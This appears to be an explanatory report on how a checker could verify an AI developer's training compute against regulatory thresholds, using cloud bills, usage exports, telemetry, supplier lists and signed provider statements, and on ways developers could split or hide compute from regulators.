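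The prospectus better supports a different leak, The Information's report that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure is almost the same as the total implied by the prospectus for that year, and the 2025 figure is 7% below it. The prospectus category includes infrastructure, which may cover more than cloud bills, so the figures are about as close as anyone could expect.

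Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* uses The Information's reporting to split Anthropic's 2025 computing spending into $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. Epoch derives the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, so it depends on how Anthropic defines its margin. Given the problems with OpenAI's categories, a checker shouldn't rely too heavily on that figure.

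### Small sums and DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Spending totals are more useful when they are small, because a small total can rule out a large training run. At $1.30 an hour, the minimum of 14.0 million H100-hours needed to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $18 million. A developer whose whole computing bill, before credits, was below that amount could not have crossed the threshold on H100s at that price. For the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the equivalent amount is about $1.8 million. A checker would still have to rule out free capacity, unusually cheap chips and chips the developer owns.

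In December 2024, DeepSeek published a technical report on V3 that gave a training cost of $5.576 million. The company calculated this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. No provider billed DeepSeek for that amount, though many readers took it for what the company had spent.

The reported hours are therefore the evidence, and the dollar figure adds nothing to them. Dividing $5.576 million by a price of $1.30 an hour gives 4.3 million hours, while dividing by $4 gives 1.4 million. Neither estimate is better informed than DeepSeek's own number, and the only way to get DeepSeek's number from the dollar figure is to use the $2 price it chose.

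An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100 in these formats, but its main disadvantage is slower connections between chips. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, 2.788 million hours come to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The model-based rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The reported hours are therefore plausible for a model of that size, although DeepSeek is the source of both the hours and the model figures.

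DeepSeek said in the same report that the cost covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. A bill for the whole project would have been larger, so a checker who divided it by the correct hourly price would have got more hours than the final run used.

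## Separating one training run from everything else on the bill

The hypothetical developer had servers running for 40.8 million of the 44.2 million GPU-hours it paid for, but it claims only 35.4 million for its training run. The invoice doesn't show whether the other 5.4 million running hours went to failed runs, tests of finished models, customers' requests or something else.

This developer is unusually easy to check because 80% of the hours it paid for went into one run. OpenAI trained several models in 2024, and according to an estimate cited by Epoch, final training runs took less than half of its R&D compute that year. Assigning all the R&D hours to one model would have overstated that model's training compute by much more than a factor of two.

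### Tags, accounts and dates

A usage export offers several ways to divide the total. Each row names the account that ran the server, which Google calls a project and Azure a subscription. Rows can also carry tags, short labels that a customer attaches to its servers to keep track of costs. Suppose the developer's export looks like this:

| Tag | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| `main-run` | 35.4 million |
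| `research` | 3.1 million |
| No tag | 2.3 million |
| Unused reservation | 3.4 million |
| **Total** | **44.2 million** |

The first row matches the claim exactly, but the match is weak evidence because the developer wrote the tags, and the provider copies them into the export without checking what the servers did. Engineers also forget to tag servers, so the 2.3 million untagged hours could include part of the run. On AWS, a customer has to activate a tag for billing before it appears in the export, so even a developer that tagged its servers carefully might have an export without tags.

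Mislabelling matters most near a threshold. A 16-bit run of 7.5 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation comes to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. If the developer tagged 600,000 of those hours as "evaluation", the total on the bill would still be correct, but the run would appear to have used 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

Accounts are slightly better evidence. The provider records which account started each server, and the customer can't edit that record. But the customer decides what each account is for, and can run several projects in the same account.

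The dates and the number of servers come from the provider's own systems, so they are the best evidence in the export. In hourly rows, a large training run should appear as a block of servers that stay on together for weeks. Here the checker would look for 2,048 servers tagged `main-run` from the first day to the last. If the tag covered 1,100 servers for the first 30 days and about 2,520 after that, the total would be nearly the same, but the developer's claim to have used 16,384 chips for 90 days would be false.

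Heim and colleagues point out that the layout of the provider's network shows whether two machines could communicate, and therefore whether they could have worked on the same calculation. Two groups of 1,024 servers without a fast link between them were probably doing separate jobs, although some developers can train one model across several sites.

A steady block of servers could still contain more than one run. If the developer abandoned its first attempt after 20 days and restarted with different settings, the servers would have stayed on and the export would look the same. The remaining 70 days would come to 27.5 million GPU-hours, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether the first 20 days also count depends on the accounting rule. They might under the wide count that Casper and colleagues recommend.

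### Two ways to measure a compute budget

The provider can learn more from the hardware than from the bill. Heim and colleagues describe two ways the provider can estimate how much compute a customer used.

A **theoretical compute budget** is an estimate based on billed hours and an assumed utilisation. We have used this kind of estimate so far, and for the developer's 44.2 million hours it came to 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

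An **empirical compute budget** replaces the assumed utilisation with measurements. Accelerators have counters that record, for example, how many instructions they have executed. A provider can also measure how much power the chips and servers use, and how much data moves between them and in and out of a chip's memory.

The kinds of data differ in who already collects them and how easily a customer could distort them, by Heim and colleagues' account:

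| Data | Does the provider collect it? | Could the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware type and hours | Yes, for billing | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work would probably run slower |
| Activity of a chip's cores and memory | Some providers do | Yes, but the work would probably run slower |
| Code, training data and settings | No, by design | The customer decides what to show |

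None of these measurements directly counts training FLOP. A working chip uses much more power than an idle one, but its power use doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of arithmetic it does, so the provider would have to calibrate the relationship for each type of chip. Traffic between two servers suggests that they were working on the same job, even if the provider doesn't know what the job was. Traffic in and out of the cluster can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part.

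The word "utilisation" can mislead a checker here. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports "GPU utilisation" as the share of time in which the chip was running any program. In a busy cluster this can be above 90% while the chips do arithmetic at 40% of their peak speed. A checker who put a reading of 95% into the formula for the developer's run would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than double the real figure and above California's threshold.

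Accurate counters can also give a higher total than the developer's own calculation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating all of them once adds about a third to the operations. The counters would then show 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that totals 5.0 × 10^25 under the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Both numbers would be right, so the checker has to ask whether the developer's figure includes the repeated work.

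### Can a provider recognise a training run?

Even an exact count of operations includes everything the chips did. To find how many of those operations were for training, the provider has to work out what kind of job was running. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to be fairly distinctive. Such a run would use tens of thousands of accelerators at a nearly constant speed, with regular patterns of communication between them and little internet traffic. Serving customers is quite different because requests keep arriving from outside and demand changes through the day. Six commercial providers told the researchers in interviews that they often already collect this kind of data to understand customers' workloads and improve their services.

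Researchers have had some success in recognising workloads automatically. Classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators, could tell AI workloads apart across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Researchers got similar results for other kinds of high-performance computing, in some cases from power use alone.

There are good reasons to doubt that a provider would do as well with a frontier developer. The researchers mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers. They also tested only a few types and sizes of hardware. And recognising an architecture is easier than picking out the main run, which is what our checker needs the provider to do. An experiment on a smaller version of the developer's model could have the same architecture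 as the main run.

An error rate of 5% is also high when few of the jobs are frontier training runs. If a provider classified 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which were frontier training runs, and got 5% of each group wrong, it would correctly flag 19 runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Heim and colleagues worry about the consequences of mistakenly reporting a customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are running, comparing the declarations with the classifier's results, and investigating the unclear cases.

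*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a newer test that is closer to the checker's question. The test used readings such as temperature, power, clock speed and memory use, taken from Nvidia GPUs once a second. A classifier identified training from these readings with 98.2% accuracy across different hardware, assuming the operator acted in good faith. A dishonest operator could forge or replay the readings, because they come from software the operator controls. On a rented server, the operator may be the customer. The method would need tamper-resistant counters to be reliable against a dishonest developer.

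A customer could also disguise a training run, for example by dividing it into smaller jobs. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a bank transfer into small payments to stay below a reporting limit. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist explored the forms such splitting could take and developed a way to detect it from what cloud providers can realistically observe. But it is easier to notice that a customer is splitting up its work than to identify all the pieces and add them up accurately.

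### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is hard for classifiers that separate training from inference, because it alternates between generating practice answers and updating the model. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take most of the compute. To a provider, it may look much like serving customers, except that the answers stay inside the cluster.

SB 53 counts both parts of reinforcement learning, writing answers and updating the model, as training. Suppose the developer's other 5.4 million used hours all went into reinforcement learning on the same model, and three quarters of that time was spent writing answers. A classifier that recognised only the updates would add about 1.4 million hours to the run and miss about 4.1 million.

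The missing hours also need their own utilisation figure, because models generate answers one token at a time and the chips typically spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. At 10% utilisation for generating answers and 40% for updates, the 5.4 million hours come to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40% throughout, they would come to 7.7 × 10^24. The choice makes little difference here, since the developer's total would be 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP with the lower figure and 5.8 × 10^25 with the higher one.

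The utilisation assumption could make a large difference for a model with more reinforcement learning. If that stage had used another 35.4 million hours, as many as the main run, the total would be 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP with a separate utilisation figure for each stage, and 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP with 40% for every stage. Carelessly assuming 40% throughout would therefore put the model above California's threshold.

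### Anthropic's figures for July

The developer knows which jobs it ran, so the simplest way to divide the hours is to use its own records. In September 2026, Anthropic published some information of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company as saying it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development.

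Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research between July 13 and July 20. Press reports agree on that figure but disagree about what a second one, 12%, measures. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes it as safety research's share of the compute used for R&D done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as the share of all R&D compute used for AI-driven work. At least one report must have misdescribed the 12% figure.

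Neither version would help much in checking a training run. The percentages cover about a week, come without a number of hours, and don't separate final training runs from experiments. They also depend on how Anthropic sorts its work. According to IT之家, the 6% leaves out research that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers. Anthropic describes the measurements as a prototype and says that comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent verification.

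Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data so that they can monitor figures like these, but they might not be able to publish all their evidence. METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Someone checking training compute might have to accept similar terms. Those terms would be tolerable if the checker only had to report whether a run crossed a threshold, since publishing "below 10^26" would disclose very little, but readers would have to trust the checker's arithmetic.

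### A proposal for GPU-hour logs

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to check that the compute they could see was used as claimed and that the company had no hidden compute. A week later, Dean and Larsen published a detailed method.

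Every entry in the company's log of GPU-hours would have a time window. For R&D jobs, the log would also record the owner, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output was later used for training. Recording that use would be very useful for finding synthetic training data, whose generation the European guidelines count toward training compute.

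The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and estimate how much of its capacity was idle. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs by whether they helped make models more capable. The company might publish the results every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, so that outsiders could judge the sorting. In an invented example, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities R&D, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle.

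Dean and Larsen designed the system to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities R&D. It would need some changes before an auditor could use it to calculate a model's total training compute. The published category of capabilities R&D combines final training runs with experiments and data preparation. The log is more detailed, but its R&D entries have no field for the model, so an auditor would have to connect jobs to a model through their code and datasets. Answers that a model generates for practice during reinforcement learning are listed under internal inference.

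One sample entry lists 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s for running a file called `train.py`. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit, that is about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It would take nearly 290 entries of that size to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold, so leaving out a few dozen could change whether a model near the threshold appears to reach it. A simple improvement would be to give every job that contributes to a model the same model name.

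Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand serious cheating, such as executives lying or employees conspiring without the leadership's knowledge. Two of the loopholes that worry them most, using compute outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work, might not require a deliberate lie. A team that wants its project to count as safety research can usually find an argument for it. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they aren't doing these things, in documents that carry legal penalties for false statements.

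Dean and Larsen also argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This is a forecast about a system that nobody has built, so it deserves much less confidence than a measured error rate. They say they are "not very confident" in any particular detail of the proposal.

Even if the forecast is right, 6% of a large company's compute is a lot. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which provide 585 million H100-hours every two weeks. If the error grows in proportion to the total, it would be 35 million hours, about as much as the hypothetical developer's whole training run. An error of that size might be acceptable for a policy that limits a company's overall research, but over a few months it could conceal the training of a model above California's threshold.

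### The number format decides

Suppose the checker can't separate the developer's training run from its other work, and so counts every hour. At peak 16-bit speed, 44.2 million H100-hours would produce 1.57 × 10^26 FLOP. To reach 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have needed 63.5% utilisation, which is rare in a large run. At peak 8-bit speed, the same hours would produce 3.15 × 10^26 FLOP, so 31.7% utilisation would be enough.

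Removing the unused hours, or everything except the claimed run, raises the required utilisation:

| Hours counted | Utilisation needed for 10^26 in 16-bit | Utilisation needed for 10^26 in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| All hours paid for (44.2 million) | 63.5% | 31.7% |
| Hours with servers on (40.8 million) | 68.8% | 34.4% |
| The claimed run (35.4 million) | 79.4% | 39.7% |

A 16-bit run almost certainly stayed below the threshold, even if every tag in the export is false, but the checker can't rule out that an 8-bit run crossed it, even if all the tags are true. Separating the hours changes the utilisation needed to reach the threshold by 16 percentage points in 16-bit and 8 in 8-bit, while switching from 16-bit to 8-bit halves it.

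Reaching 32% to 40% of the 8-bit peak is possible but difficult. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit, and its reported 2.788 million hours, together with the model-based estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, imply that it achieved only about 17% of that peak. At that rate, the developer's 44.2 million hours would produce 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold. However, DeepSeek's chips had slower connections than ordinary H100s, and its model used only a small part of its parameters for each token, which makes high utilisation harder. A developer with better hardware and a simpler model could do much better, so this one example can't establish whether the developer reached 32% to 40%.

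The checker therefore needs to know which number format the developer used. The training code and its settings should show this, and the logs may too. The provider's counters might help if they count 8-bit and 16-bit instructions separately. The format of the finished model isn't good evidence, because a developer can train in 16-bit and convert the model to 8-bit afterwards.

The size of the training dataset is another check, because an estimate based on parameters and training tokens doesn't depend on the number format. For instance, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens would take about 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had secretly trained the same model in 8-bit at 40% utilisation, it would have processed about 42 trillion tokens in the same 90 days. The checker could ask to see the dataset and a log of the tokens processed by each date, and compare those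 dates with the hours in the provider's export.

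## Finding compute that the bills leave out

Every check so far has started from one provider's records, which can be accurate to the last hour and still leave out much of what a developer used. Suppose the checker has confirmed all 44.2 million GPU-hours in the hypothetical developer's export, and then learns that a second provider billed the developer for another 20 million H100-hours in the same 90 days. The total is now 64.2 million, and a 16-bit run needs much lower utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP:

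| Hours counted at the first provider | Utilisation needed, first provider only | Utilisation needed, with the second provider's 20 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| All hours paid for (44.2 million) | 63.5% | 43.7% |
| Hours with servers on (40.8 million) | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| The claimed run (35.4 million) | 79.4% | 50.7% |

A utilisation of 43.7% is ordinary for a large run. The developer may still have stayed below California's threshold, because all 64.2 million hours come to 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and the second cluster may have only served customers. But the checker can no longer use the bills to rule out a 16-bit run above the threshold.

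Including the missing supplier adds 20 million hours, a larger change than any correction to the first bill. Removing that bill's idle time subtracts 3.4 million hours, and removing everything except the claimed run subtracts 8.8 million.

A smaller supplier could also have changed the finding. At 50% utilisation, a 16-bit run needs 56.2 million H100-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP, so 11.9 million missing hours would change the finding. About 5,500 H100s would supply those hours in 90 days, at a total of $30 million at the developer's price of $2.50 an hour. The checker can use these figures to decide how hard to look, since six missing suppliers at $5 million each would change the finding and a forgotten $200,000 account would not.

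### Where the missing hours could be

A second provider is the simplest gap. There are several others, and the last three may leave no cloud bill at all:

| Source of the hours | What happens to the bill | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | It goes to the developer separately | The second provider |
| Affiliate or contractor | It goes to the affiliate or contractor | That company and its provider |
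| Reseller | The original provider bills the reseller | The reseller |
| Partner's cluster, used free | There may be none | The partner |
| Machines leased directly | The developer pays rent for equipment, perhaps with no count of hours | The lessor and the site operator |
| Machines the developer owns | There is none for their use | The chip seller and the electricity supplier |

Compute used by contractors is easy to overlook. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but a developer can pay another company to produce that data. The contractor then rents the chips, and the developer's accounts show only a payment for data. The checker would have to ask the contractor how many accelerator-hours the work took.

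If the developer had bought its extra 20 million hours through a reseller, the cloud provider's customer would be the reseller, and the provider could truthfully answer that it had never supplied the developer.

A customer can hide its identity by renting compute through a shell company. Heim and Egan (2023) discussed this risk in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which advised the US Commerce Department on export controls. At the time, the controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips through the cloud. Heim and Egan recommended that providers find out who ultimately owns a customer and who runs it, because the name on the account may not reveal either.

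### When the developer owns the chips

Google and Meta train largely on their own hardware, so most of their training doesn't appear on any outside provider's bills. Google also rents some GPUs from SpaceX. A checker who collected only outside bills would count those GPUs but miss Google's TPUs.

Bills also leave out the compute SpaceX uses for its own AI business. According to the prospectus passage that Willison quoted, SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, one of the two sites where it also sells capacity to Anthropic. SpaceX invoices Anthropic for that capacity, but training Grok 5 produces no invoice to an outside customer.

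Heim and colleagues warn that a provider and a developer inside the same company have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They compare the problem to corporations that run their own banks, and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by a regulator. They also mention a chip registry, which would require companies to report sales and transfers of advanced chips. The checker could then get a chip count from someone other than the developer.

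To find compute that the cloud bills leave out, a checker can ask for chip purchase invoices, delivery records and electricity bills. According to Anthropic's announcement of its first SpaceX deal, Colossus 1 has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.36 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 20 million GPU-hours would use about 27 million kilowatt-hours, which should show up on an electricity bill. This estimate is rough because 300 megawatts is the site's capacity rather than its measured use, and other sites have different chips and cooling.

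A company that rents nearly all its compute can still own a significant number of chips. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If all of the $482 million had gone on GPUs at an assumed $30,000 each, it would have bought about 16,000, nearly as many as the hypothetical developer used for its whole run. Much of the money probably went on other things, so a checker would want the breakdown.

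### One developer, many suppliers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX are only the biggest names among Anthropic's compute suppliers. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* also lists a $10 billion contract with Volta for a data centre in Norway, a $5 billion server deal with the chip maker AMD and a 20-year, $9.1 billion compute deal with Riot Platforms. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus put its deals with Nscale and Lambda, another specialist cloud, at up to $86 billion together, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

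Anthropic can also move work between these suppliers. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that decides which jobs run on which chips across its clouds, covering Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. A checker therefore can't assume that a particular model was trained at a particular supplier. But if this software keeps logs, they may be the best single record of where Anthropic's jobs ran, although Anthropic itself would have produced them.

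Anthropic also has a plan, which it calls Anthropic Direct, to depend less on the big clouds. It leases chips itself and houses them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, and Anthropic expects the plan to make up a growing share of its investment in compute.

With Anthropic Direct, the checker has to piece together the record from several companies instead of one cloud provider. A chip lessor knows what equipment it supplied, and the site operator knows when the machines had power. Possibly neither meters accelerator-hours, because neither needs to for its invoices. The checker would then have to multiply the number of chips by the time since delivery, as with any cluster lease.

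A checker who starts looking for directly leased machines only at the end of September 2026 could miss a working site. Forlini describes Anthropic as starting to sign purchase commitments and leases for Anthropic Direct around September 30. But Global Data Center Hub reports that the first such site opened during 2026 and that by June 30 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun. Anthropic had earlier announced $50 billion of custom-built data centres with the company Fluidstack. Those sites, in Texas and New York, were due to open throughout 2026.

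Many of the other contracts can't have contributed to a model trained in 2026. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Kentucky that the landlord, TeraWulf, will deliver in late 2027 and early 2028. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a platform that will develop data centres and lease them to Anthropic. The checker should record such deals but add no hours for them until the machines arrive.

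The same chips can also appear under several names. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a separate financing vehicle that owns more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic. Investors lent it $34.5 billion, and Broadcom supports $30 billion of that debt. Google, Broadcom, the vehicle and a site operator could all truthfully report a connection with these chips. If the checker added up their reports, it would count the same chips up to four times.

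### A signed list, and replies from everyone else

The checker can start by asking the developer for a complete list of its compute suppliers, signed by someone with authority to answer for the company. The list should have one row for each cluster, with its owner, its operator, the company that sends the bill, and the dates the developer had access. It should cover affiliates, contractors, and free capacity. The list could still be false, but the signature makes it harder for the developer to explain an omission later as a misunderstanding.

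The list of suppliers has to cover the whole training period, because suppliers change quickly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. A list from the start of a quarter in which Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term compute could be badly out of date by the end.

Next, the checker writes to every provider that could plausibly have supplied the missing hours, including those the developer didn't name. A provider's statement that it supplied nothing is useful because the developer could then hide compute bought there only if the provider lied too. A missing reply isn't evidence either way, so the checker shouldn't record it as zero hours. Many providers will refuse to discuss a customer without permission, so the developer should give written consent for all of them to reply, and refusing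 to do so may suggest that it is hiding compute.

*SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* (杨) quotes Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as saying there are more than 200 specialist AI clouds. The checker needs to write first to those that could have spared thousands of H100s for three months, which should be a much shorter list. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that renting more than 512 accelerators usually meant negotiating with the provider, so the provider's sales staff should remember a customer who rented 5,500.

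The checker has to name the right companies when questioning a provider. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are with a subsidiary called SpaceX.AI LLC, and the TeraWulf lease is with Raylan Data LLC. A parent company could check only its own contracts and honestly report that it had none. The checker should therefore ask each provider to cover every company in its own group and in the developer's group, and to say whether it sells through resellers. The checker should also write to any reseller the provider names.

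### Following the payments

The checker can test the supplier list against the developer's accounts. Every large payment in the period should match a supplier on the list or have another explanation, and the suppliers' bills should add up to roughly the computing cost the developer reports.

*Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is SpaceX's "Customer B". If so, a list of providers containing only Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have left about half of Anthropic's $9.86 billion computing cost for the third quarter of 2026 unexplained.

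If the hypothetical developer left out its second provider's bills, a checker could easily find the gap in the developer's accounts. The second provider charged $50 million for 20 million hours at $2.50 each, and the first charged $110.6 million. In Anthropic's accounts, $50 million would be half a percent of one quarter's computing cost. The checker might attribute a gap that small to timing, although the missing hours could move a model across the threshold. For a company that large, the checker has to go through individual payments as well as match totals.

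If a developer used a partner's cluster for free, payment records won't show it, so the checker has to read the partnership agreements and ask the partner. If the developer paid with credits or promissory notes instead of cash, the purchase ledger should still record the charges.

### What suppliers tell their investors

A supplier may have to disclose a contract that its customer has kept private. On May 20, 2026, SpaceX published the monthly fee that Anthropic had left out of its announcement, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported it the same day. Anthropic didn't file its prospectus publicly until October 26, so for more than five months SpaceX's filing was the better source on what Anthropic was paying for compute.

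Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, when Anthropic had no public filings of its own. Most came from investment funds that held a stake in the company, so a checker would have to search through them to find filings from suppliers.

The search also misses some of the most important deals. In the filings available by July, Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's and Amazon's large deals with Anthropic appeared only within company-wide totals. CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, issued a press release announcing a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but none of its 2026 filings mentioned Anthropic. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus, but Cape Fear Advisors found no later SpaceX filing that did.

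A supplier's filing can prove that the developer's list is incomplete. Finding nothing in the filings is only weak evidence that the list is complete, because private suppliers may not publish accounts.

### Splitting a run between providers

The developer might have left out the second provider by mistake. A developer could also deliberately divide a run among providers so that none of them sees enough compute to report. Heim and colleagues call this "structuring", the banking term for splitting up payments.

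Splitting a run across several accounts or sites at one provider does little to hide it, because the provider can combine its own records if it knows that the accounts belong to the same customer. The provider can't see what the customer rents elsewhere.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 39,000 H100s for 90 days, in 16-bit precision at 40% utilisation, using 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total. It spends 30 days at each of three providers and moves the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider supplies 28.1 million GPU-hours, or 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If providers had to report only customers who used more than 10^26 FLOP with them, none of the three would have to report this developer.

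Heim and colleagues propose that providers estimate the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the total. At its rate, the developer would reach 10^26 operations in 75 days. A rule covering any customer able to reach that threshold within 90 days would apply from about 32,500 H100s, so all three providers would have to report this developer.

The total is still needed because a developer could rent fewer chips for longer. The hypothetical developer's 20,480 GPUs at its first provider are well below the 32,500-GPU threshold, but at 40% utilisation they would reach 10^26 operations in 143 days.

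Neither measure would catch a developer that used several providers at once. With 13,000 H100s at each of the three providers for the full 90 days, each would see a third of the total compute and a third of the rate. Splitting a training run this way is harder to do well, since the sites have to exchange data during training over slower links. Providers meter data entering and leaving their clusters and sometimes bill for it, so the usage export may contain evidence of the split, but it would be weak because AI developers move large files for many other reasons.

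Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a well-placed threshold would itself discourage developers from splitting training across providers. They expected each new generation of models to need about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold were just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each provider's share below it, and few companies could supply that much compute.

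The argument works for a run of 10^27 FLOP but not for one of 1.2 × 10^26, which a developer could split between two providers. Kaplan's disclosure that some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with under 10^26 operations suggests that the smaller run is the greater concern, because runs near the threshold need the least splitting.

To catch simultaneous splitting, someone has to combine the providers' records. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies compare lists and learn only which entries they share. Providers could use it to find out whether a customer close to the threshold was also renting a lot of compute elsewhere, without revealing their other customers. This works only if both providers record the customer under the same identity. If the developer rented its second cluster through a shell company, the lists wouldn't match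 unless both providers had recorded the owner behind it.

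## Asking a provider for a signed statement and judging it

The checker now has a list of companies to write to and the hypothetical developer's permission for them to answer. Suppose the main provider replies, "We billed the customer for 35,389,440 GPU-hours." This matches the developer's claim, because 16,384 H100s supply exactly that many GPU-hours in 90 days, but it covers only the compute that was billed. If the provider had billed for 2,048 servers and supplied another 512 free of charge, the statement would still be true.

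The checker can close gaps like this one by drafting the statement and asking the provider only to fill in the figures and sign it.

### A draft for the hypothetical developer

A useful statement covers the customer and its affiliates, the dates, the chip models, the hours supplied and left idle, the sites, any exclusions, and how the provider got its figures. It also makes clear who is signing and who may rely on the signature. For the developer's 90 days, the checker might propose this:

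> 1. This statement covers the developer, every company we know belongs to its group, and any reseller we know bought for them. We have searched the records of every company in our group.
> 2. It covers the 2,160 hours from 00:00 UTC on March 1, 2026 to 00:00 UTC on May 30, 2026.
> 3. We allocated 2,560 servers to the developer for the whole period. Each had eight Nvidia H100 SXM GPUs, which makes 44,236,800 GPU-hours.
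> 4. The developer left the servers switched off for 3,436,800 of those GPU-hours.
> 5. All the servers were at one site (address attached) and shared one high-speed network.
> 6. These figures include capacity we supplied free, for credits or outside our billing system. We supplied the developer with no other accelerators, and with no training service priced by the amount of text.
> 7. We calculated the hours from our server-allocation logs, compared them with the usage export and the invoices, and attached a list of the differences.
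> 8. We do not know which models the developer trained or how many operations it performed.
> 9. I have authority to sign for the provider. The checker may rely on this statement, and we accept liability for false or careless answers. We will correct any error within 14 days of finding it.

Sentence 6 would expose the 512 free servers. "SXM" in sentence 3 specifies the version of the H100 with the peak of 989 TFLOP/s.

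The provider's own records can support some of these sentences much better than others:

| Subject | Can the provider know it? |
|---|---|
| Servers, chip model, dates and site | Yes, from its allocation logs and inventory |
| Idle hours | Partly, because it knows when a server was off but perhaps not whether a running server was working |
| No other capacity | Yes, if it has searched every company in its own group |
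| The developer's affiliates and resellers | Partly, because it depends on what customers have disclosed |
| Total FLOP | Only with a measured or assumed utilisation |
| FLOP spent on a named model | Usually not |

The customer's identity is the least reliable of the provider's own facts. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information that providers use to identify them. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, they suggest "enhanced due diligence", a banking practice that can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns a company.

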